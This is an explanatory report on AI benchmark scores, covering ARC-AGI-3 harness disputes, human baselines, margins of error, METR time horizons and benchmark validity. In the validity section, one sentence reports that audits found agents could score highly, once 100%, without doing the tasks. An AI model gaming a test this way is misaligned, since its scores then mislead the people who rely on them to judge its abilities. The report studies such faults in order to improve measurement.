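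The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests training on similar games as another possible cause, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, offer some evidence for this. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3 and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

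Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence fits both better general reasoning and practice on this type of game, but one small private benchmark can't show how much each contributed.

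### OpenAI's objection

Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI argued that the official harness had limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so that limit leaves room for about 40 grids, but a game can last hundreds of turns.

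OpenAI reran the public games with two features it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

News coverage compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores are for different games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so its 38.3% might well have been lower than Opus 5's score if both had been tested on the same games.

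Chollet largely accepted the objection. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost.

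### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the Foundation therefore tested it both ways. In the *standard harness*, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter harness* adds OpenAI's memory features, which preserve hidden reasoning and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

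| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

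With its memory intact, Astra did almost perfectly even at the lowest setting. The Foundation doesn't average scores over several runs, so the differences among the Provider Adapter scores are probably noise. Noise may also explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

The efficiency result is more surprising. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs no more actions than people do. Before launch, the Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

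Astra's notes offer some explanation. It invented a shorthand for each game, writing a planned series of moves as, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards, including one that predicted the guards' patrols and one that checked its predictions against what happened. momom2 had predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would become easy once models learned to organise their own work without a harness, and Astra came close to working that way.

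The comparison favours machines in one respect, because RHAE counts actions but not thought. A model can consider a hundred possible moves before making one, while a person with 20 minutes and no notepad often finds it quicker to press a key and see what happens. Participants weren't asked to save actions, although the models weren't told about the scoring either. The human median also describes a typical successful player, so the published averages don't show whether Astra beats the most efficient person on each level.

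Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost about $342 per game across 55 games, and its best run in the standard harness cost about $475 per game. Both runs cost far more than the $10,000 limit per run in the Foundation's testing policy. Human participants received about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. At the 42% completion rate for the public games, they received about $35 per finished game, about a tenth of the cost per game of Astra's best run.

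The Foundation also estimated that a participant's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. The payments to participants are a better comparison with a model's price, which covers hardware and much else besides energy. Model costs may fall quickly, since the cheapest of the leading harnesses in July played the public games for about $16 each.

### What a 37-point difference implies

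Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37 points, even with the same model and games. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore reflects both the model and how its memory works. The July gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 was smaller, at 22 points, so rankings in the standard harness may partly reflect how well each model performs when its earlier reasoning is lost.

It also weakens the conclusion people drew from the first results. Scores below 1% suggested that language models could hardly learn by acting, but some might have learned much more if they had had access to their earlier reasoning.

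Memory explains only part of the rise, however. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September. With retained reasoning, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 38.3% to more than 98% over the same period, though on different sets of games.

The Foundation still defends the standard harness. It gives every model the same conditions and all the information needed to solve each game, and the Foundation believes that should be enough for a future general intelligence. The standard harness is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, because participants could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The Provider Adapter also contains no advice about ARC-AGI-3, unlike the special harnesses the Foundation had wanted to exclude. The Foundation now reports both results, as it announced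 with the Astra scores.

### After saturation

Other companies caught up with OpenAI within weeks, and by November the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97%. The Foundation doesn't list which harness produced each score, but GPT-6's listed 99.95% clearly comes from the Provider Adapter. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from less than 1% to saturation in under six months.

ARC-AGI-3 is still hard for smaller and cheaper models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Both models are well above the average person at working out a rule from examples, but they can barely play ARC-AGI-3's games. Learning by acting is evidently a separate challenge, or at least one that requires a much better memory for long tasks.

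The Foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It had said at launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. The games are small, involve no chance and have definite goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended.

This position is consistent, since failing a test of learning can show that a system lacks an ability, but passing doesn't show that it has every other ability. But the Foundation had earlier made a stronger case when it released the recordings of people playing. It wrote that general intelligence will be here when a system can learn like a human, and called the dataset "the receipt" showing that this had not happened yet. Astra now learns the games with fewer actions than most successful players, so the dataset no longer supports the claim that AI has yet to learn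 like a human.

In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) also doubted how far the result extends. He contrasted it with a study in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. They wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak ideas, and reviewers rejected their papers. Buntz doesn't report that Astra took part in that study, so the comparison is weak evidence about Astra. Writing a publishable paper is also a higher bar than the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, since most of the people who set that baseline couldn't have done it.

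The Foundation plans to release a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year. As of September, it had not announced a successor, but it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Ordinary people find neither easy, so a benchmark for these abilities would need a different human baseline, probably from experts, and would no longer follow the principle of "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

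## How the four human baselines compare

The human baselines are 92% on GAIA, 78% on PlanBench, 72.36% on OSWorld and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. These figures are not a reliable ranking of how hard the benchmarks are for people, because the studies behind them differed in almost every respect, including whether the researchers removed tasks that people failed.

| Benchmark | People | Pay | Time limit | Tools | Tries | Choice of tasks | Human figure |
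|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 946 online workers | $10, possible $1 bonus | None per task | On-screen drawing tools | 3 | All 400 public evaluation tasks | 64.2%, mean success rate |
| PlanBench | 50 online participants | $8.12 an hour plus bonus | Not stated | Pen and paper | 1 | Random problem from 600 | 78%, share with a valid plan |
| GAIA | US annotators, probably 23 | Not stated | Not stated | Web and any software | 1 | Left out questions that both checkers failed | 92%, share of answers correct |
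| OSWorld | Computer science students, number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The test computer | Apparently 1 | Repaired faulty tasks | 72.36%, share of tasks done |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 people in San Diego | $115 to $150, plus $5 per task solved | 90 minutes per session | On-screen drawing tools | 2 | Kept tasks that two people solved at least partly | 66% of test grids; 100% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 (or 458) people in San Francisco | $115 to $140, plus $5 per game finished | 20 to 30 minutes per game | None | 1, with restarts of a level | Kept games that two people finished | Median actions of those who completed a level |

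The figure of 23 annotators for GAIA is an inference. Mialon and colleagues report their annotators' age, sex and degrees only as percentages, and 23 is the smallest group in which all of these match whole numbers of people. The group includes people who wrote questions as well as those who checked them, so the 92% score may come from fewer than 23 people.

### What researchers ask of a human baseline

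Human baselines are often poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks in which models answer questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for people, and only one stated the screen resolution.

They also measured how much such details matter by testing 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. People saw the question either before the picture or only afterwards, and could view the picture either for as long as they liked or for 80 milliseconds. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0% across these conditions, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who only glimpsed the picture, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and had unlimited viewing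 time.

The 80-millisecond glimpse exaggerates the problem, since hardly anyone would set an ordinary baseline that way. The two conditions without a time limit differed by only 5 points. But some ordinary choices mattered more. Accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when people chose from a benchmark's original answer options instead of two. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but people in this study reached at most 60.6%, even with only two options, probably in large part because they couldn't zoom in.

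Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. They also recommend reporting the test conditions, the number of people per question and how much those people agreed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that developers should disclose any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps. Among the benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-1 has the most complete public data, with step-by-step records of people's attempts at all 800 public tasks. GAIA and OSWorld have no stated number of participants.

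Researchers disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. None of the studies in the table used one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is much harder to beat than an average, and would probably be harder still with more experts. Either choice can be reasonable, but beating the best of several specialists is a very different achievement from beating a representative sample.

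*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues against using any single point of comparison, whether "average person" or "expert". It proposes a separate scale for each capability, with levels that correspond to proportions of the whole human population. The spread of human scores on ARC-AGI-1 shows why this is attractive. LeGris and Vong found that a third of people solved every task they tried and a sixth solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on every task, about 11% would solve all five of their tasks and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts account for some of the difference, since a person who leaves after one task has solved either everything or nothing, but people probably also differ a lot in ability. Placing a machine on such a scale would require many people to do many of the same tasks, and five tasks each is far too few.

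### Which tasks stay in

GAIA's human score excludes questions that both checkers failed, which can only raise the score. ARC-AGI-2 is the only case where the published data show how large this kind of effect is. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, and 66% when only the selected tasks are counted. Moving tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set had the opposite effect, because those tasks don't count towards anyone's score.

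For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation discarded some games and had others reworked. When too few people finished a game, staff watched recordings to see where players got stuck, and the developer revised it. Adjusting the games to suit people fits the aim of "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", but it makes the human results a poor guide to how people handle unfamiliar games in general.

The two ARC studies also differ in how they counted people who gave up quickly. In ARC-AGI-2, anyone who looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as having attempted it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an attempt at a game required more than 30 actions, and that the Foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort. Quick quitters therefore lower the success rate in the first study but are mostly left out of the second.

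The selection of participants and tasks in OSWorld lowered the human score. The students had never used the software, and many tasks came from popular forum questions and tutorials, which people look up because they can't work out the answer themselves. A language model may have read the thread that explains the solution. Xie and colleagues also repaired some tasks during the human tests, but do not state whether students tried the repaired versions.

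A rough calculation shows how much these rules matter. Suppose two students had tried each OSWorld task and the team had dropped every task that both failed, as in GAIA's human score. If students had a 72.36% chance of solving each task, the formula from the GAIA section would put the same students' score at 1 ÷ (2 − 0.7236), or 78%, about six points higher. The increase would be larger if some tasks were much harder than others.

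PlanBench and the ARC-AGI-1 study had no such filter. LeGris and Vong even kept the five evaluation tasks that nobody solved. The lower human figures from both studies are therefore closer to what people achieve on unscreened tasks.

### How much could be chance

If *p* is the share of successes in *n* attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tasks are a random sample of similar ones.

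| Result | Based on | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld students, 72.36% | 267 of 369 tasks, assuming one try each | ± 4.6 |
| GAIA annotators, 92% | about 850 answers | ± 1.8 |
| Best GAIA system, 93.36% | 281 of 301 questions | ± 2.8 |
| PlanBench participants, 78% | 39 of 50 people | about ± 11 |
| ARC-AGI-1 workers, 64.2% | averages for 400 tasks | ± 2.2 |

When both scores are uncertain, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For GAIA this is about 3.3 points, so the best system's 1.4-point lead could easily be due to chance. A system would need to score about 95% to be clearly ahead.

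On OSWorld, a system tested once on every task would need to score about 79% to clearly beat the students. HIPPO Agent (74.5%) and Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) scored above the students, but not by enough. Among the main entries in the OSWorld section, Holo3 was the first to clearly beat them, scoring 80.4% in April 2026.

The true margins of error for the human scores are probably wider, because a few people did many of the tasks and one unusually able student could affect dozens of results. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise than these overall scores, because an easy set of tasks helps both people and machines, but researchers would need to publish which tasks people failed.

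GAIA's 92% also doesn't quite fit the other published figures. Both annotators answered 55% of the questions correctly. On another 13%, one was right and the other made a mistake. Together these are the 68% of questions that counted as valid, and they imply a human score of

*(2 × 55 + 13) ÷ (2 × 68) = 90%*

Mialon and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is about as large as the best system's lead.

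Human baselines can have larger uncertainties than sampling error. For ARC-AGI-1, sampling error is about two points either way, but the average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9% depending on how dropouts are treated. For ARC-AGI-3, some baselines are based on very few people. Only two people finished the game bp35, and only two finished sp80. Under ARC Prize's scoring rules, the human baseline for the last level of each of these games, which counts the most, is the action count of the slower of the two players.

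### Tries, time, money and practice

Extra tries can help people much more than AI systems. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, people solved 47.8% on the first try, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. LeGris and Vong compare them with two AI systems from 2024, for which a second try raised the scores from 19.3% to 20.7% and from 38.5% to 42.0%. The gap between people and these systems would have been much smaller if each had been given a single try. A person who has understood the rule but coloured one cell wrongly can fix the mistake once told that the answer is wrong.

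Human times on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are a poor measure of how much harder the newer puzzles are, partly because the two studies differed in pay and time limits, which affect how people work. On ARC-AGI-1, online workers with a nearly flat fee and no time limit per task spent a mean of 6 minutes 39 seconds per try. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the median time per test grid was 2.3 minutes. A few very slow workers may have raised the ARC-AGI-1 mean, but the ARC-AGI-2 participants in San Diego also had more reason to hurry.

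Machine costs vary more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists leading runs on GAIA's 165 public questions that cost between $73 and $1,686, or roughly $0.44 to $10 per question. The most expensive run scored 57.6%, less than one that cost $122. A person earning $20 an hour would cost about $3.50 per question at the annotators' average pace, so machines in 2025 were not reliably cheaper than people.

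The argument for equalising such conditions is that otherwise nobody can tell what caused a difference in scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore calls for the same instructions, response format and tools for people and machines. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding model as the systems they competed with, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

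But identical conditions can make a comparison worse. If people had to read ARC grids as rows of digits, as models do, the test would mostly measure how well they read digits. Researchers also cannot equalise practice, because models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

How closely conditions should be equalised depends on the question. An employer choosing between a person and an agent wants to know what each can do with its usual tools at a given price, and has no reason to slow the agent down or take away the person's notebook. Someone asking whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person must account for practice, at least roughly. For most purposes it is enough to report how the conditions differed. This takes little effort, but GAIA and OSWorld did it only in part.

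### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure the length of tasks instead of setting a score to beat. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which covers more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
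2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task.
3. It runs each agent six times on every task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The length at which this chance is 50% is the agent's *time horizon*.

If a task takes people a time *t* and the agent's horizon is *h*, the curve has the form

*1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

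where *b* determines how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty in human terms, not of how long an agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. It corrected a calculation mistake in March, so this number may have changed slightly. At that pace, a model would reach 16 hours in early 2027. But as early as May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. This suggests that progress had sped up and that METR was running out of sufficiently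 long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time horizons can therefore saturate in practice, even though they have no built-in maximum as percentages do.

The human data have weaknesses that METR mostly acknowledges. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. If a fourth person gives up after eight hours, the mean stays at two, although counting those eight hours would raise it to 2.8. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who does similar work every day, because the professionals it timed knew nothing about the project beforehand. It compares their times with those of a new hire or a freelancer. For some tasks, METR had no reliable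 human times and used experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless the errors are proportionally larger for long tasks. They may well be, since people are more likely to give up on long tasks.

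Human time is also only a rough guide to what a machine finds difficult. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The mismatch is greater between fields. In its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* run, GPT-5 answered only 62.8% of GAIA's questions, which took people about ten minutes on average, although a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would suggest that it could do nearly all ten-minute tasks. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, so ten minutes of web research and ten minutes of programming are not equally hard for a machine.

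## What the scores show about general capability

The best AI systems now do at least about as well as the typical person tested on ARC-AGI, GAIA, OSWorld and PlanBench's plain Blocksworld problems. These scores alone don't show that the systems can reason, plan and act about as well as people in general.

That conclusion assumes that the scores are sound, that the tests measure the abilities they are named after, and that those abilities carry over to other tasks. Someone who is 80% sure of each assumption, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three.

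### The case for a general ability

One argument that benchmark scores reflect general capability is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming too. There would be no reason to expect this if every benchmark measured an unrelated skill.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends on this pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which combines results from many benchmarks and estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, all on one scale. The statistics come from educational and psychological testing. In the simplest version, known as the Rasch model, a system with capability *c* succeeds at a task of difficulty *d* with probability

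*1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − c))*

Suppose system A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. By this formula, the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. If system B took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it should score about 88% on the easy one. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, including models released years apart.

The ranking of models changes fairly little with the choice of benchmarks. If it changed a lot, a single number per model would be of little use. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, uses a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch AI's, yet the two rankings of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was almost the same for programming alone (0.85) and mathematics alone (0.84).

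*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found an even closer match between its own capability measure and Epoch AI's index, although the two use different benchmarks. Their correlation across 118 model versions was 0.95, so either one accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. The paper also estimates that demand for a model rises with its score on either measure, so the scores seem to track something customers value.

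Results on individual test questions support the same conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They then predicted which questions each model would get right, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. A reasoning test was therefore, if anything, slightly more like a knowledge test than like another reasoning test.

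The other part of the case is that models became more useful in practice. The usual example is GPT-6 Astra, which scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. Writers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra on practical tasks before its release and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". OpenAI reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 while taking about 47% less time per task.

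Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to the model, defines artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that definition. He calls the model jagged because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, although simple errors are no longer the main problem.

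Early users' impressions are weak evidence because the users chose their own tasks and had no human results for comparison. The correlations between benchmark scores are much stronger evidence, but they don't show what the benchmarks have in common.

### Whether the scores are sound

Benchmarks can have large faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of AI agents. It covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It also covers *outcome validity*, which means that the scoring method passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task. The remaining items concern reporting, such as disclosing known weaknesses and giving margins of error.

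The team applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, including GAIA and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. The table gives the size of some of the errors, including those in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark the team used as a case study.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use websites | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
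| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit security weaknesses in websites | About 33 points too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handle customer requests | Up to 40 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Use a web browser | 28 points too low |

Audits have also shown that an agent could get a high score on some benchmarks, in one case 100%, without doing the tasks.

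The OSWorld error made agents look less capable than they were, because changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. That share, 28%, matches the reported error, so an agent probably lost at most 28 points on the Chrome tasks. Across all 369 tasks, the maximum loss would be 3.5 points. XLANG Lab repaired many such faults in July 2025.

Errors of this size cannot explain OSWorld's rise from 12% to 86% or GAIA's from 15% to 93%, but they matter much more when a system leads people by only one or two points. Harnesses and chance add further uncertainty. Astra's two best ARC-AGI-3 scores were 37 points apart, and repeated GAIA runs gave varying results. The reported score for a single model can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft announcement and 99.99% in the live one, and that the company attributed the difference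 to routine checking.

Benchmark makers have started to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own test of AI agents in scientific research and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap. But faults are still common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October on Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for a verdict.

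### Whether the tests measure reasoning, planning and autonomy

A benchmark can be scored accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers guard against this. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered a standard set of questions about each one.

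| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning is contested. Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, covered by 18.5% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their subject as a combination of several abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately, but ARC-AGI-3 instead gives a single score for four abilities.

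These figures describe what benchmark makers documented, and a poorly documented test can still be good. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly subjective. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

PlanBench has the clearest subject of the four families because classical planning has a formal definition, but this kind of planning is much narrower than what most people mean by the word. ARC-AGI has a broader subject, intelligence, which Chollet defined with unusual care but many researchers would define differently. OSWorld tests a recognisable ability, doing what users ask on a computer, though a system may succeed by writing code instead of using menus. GAIA mixes searching, reading and calculating, and its score does not show which of these went wrong.

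Desai and colleagues tested validity more directly by comparing rankings. If "reasoning" names a distinct ability, models should rank more similarly on two reasoning tests than on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Most capability benchmarks did not show this pattern. The finding supports the idea of a general ability, but it also undermines the labels, because a high score on a "reasoning" test may be no better evidence of reasoning than a high score on a "knowledge" test.

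The researchers also sorted benchmarks by format: multiple choice, free answers that must match exactly, and free answers that a language model judges. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. ARC-AGI, PlanBench, GAIA and OSWorld all use tasks whose results a program can check, so some of the agreement among them may come from that, and much real work has no such check. The study did not test this directly, since it used only benchmarks in which a model gives one answer to one prompt, which excludes agent benchmarks like OSWorld.

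Scores could also rise together even if the abilities were separate. Newer AI models tend to have more computing power, more training data and better training methods, and developers work on mathematics, programming and computer use at the same time. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for overall model quality in their comparisons.

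The scores may reflect one general ability or many abilities that developers have improved side by side. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next model's score on an existing benchmark, but it matters a great deal for a task that developers have not worked on. Improving a general ability should also improve performance on the new task, while improving many separate abilities may not.

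Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, which Epoch AI has since revised to 169 and 166. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a more extreme case, since it does well on ARC-AGI-2 but can barely play ARC-AGI-3's games.

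*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that the index supports comparisons between models but not claims about how capable a model is in absolute terms. The correlations may show that models have a general ability, but they can't show that this ability has reached human level, because no person has a score on the index.

### Tests that people find easy

ARC Prize chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Failures on these tasks are informative, but successes are harder to interpret. As in Chollet's chess example, a machine may succeed without the broader abilities that the same success would suggest in a person.

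Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Students who can solve them could also handle larger numbers, given more time, so the contest doesn't need to test this. Language models, however, struggled with larger numbers, and their AIME scores did not reveal this weakness.

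A test built from tasks that machines currently fail targets known weaknesses, and developers can then work on exactly those. When the scores rise, the known weaknesses have gone, but there may be others that nobody thought to test.

Every test has a limited number of questions, including the tests people use to choose employees and students. A score is informative if it predicts performance elsewhere, and researchers can check that regardless of why the tasks were chosen. ARC Prize has released three versions of its benchmark, and machines caught up faster each time, even on ARC-AGI-3, which has a different format.

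A general ability would produce this kind of acceleration, but so would larger budgets and more practice on similar puzzles, which probably contributed to the rise on ARC-AGI-2. Settling the argument about easy tests therefore requires evidence from other tasks.

### From small games to a commercial one

Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch AI's tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long run of battles. The tests offer a modest check on whether skill at ARC-AGI-3's small games goes together with skill at a full-sized game. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

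The game is almost ten years old, so models' training data includes a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, though the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. This suggests that Astra's skill did not come only from advice in its training data.

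Top players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty in the original and about 95% in the sequel. These players are far more skilled than the members of the public who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, so the two results are compatible. Astra learns simple games more efficiently than a typical successful player, but it plays a complicated one much worse than dedicated players do.

### Paid and professional work

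The broadest claims about general capability concern work, and several benchmarks now test this directly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI system's work is at least as good.

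The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| System | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, 14 points above the students, but matched the professional on fewer than one freelance project in six. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and matched the professional on 8.3% of projects. These results are the clearest evidence that an OSWorld score doesn't measure how much computer work a system can do. The reversed rankings on users' own tasks in *Computer Agent Arena* support the same conclusion.

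Still, human level on this measure may be well below 100%, so a score of 15.8% does not mean 15.8% of human level. The AI's work is compared with that of the professional who did the project, and another freelancer would not match that person every time. Two equally good professionals whose work never tied would each win half of the comparisons. The rate also rose more than sixfold from the launch result to Fable 5, partly because of better harnesses. The results don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

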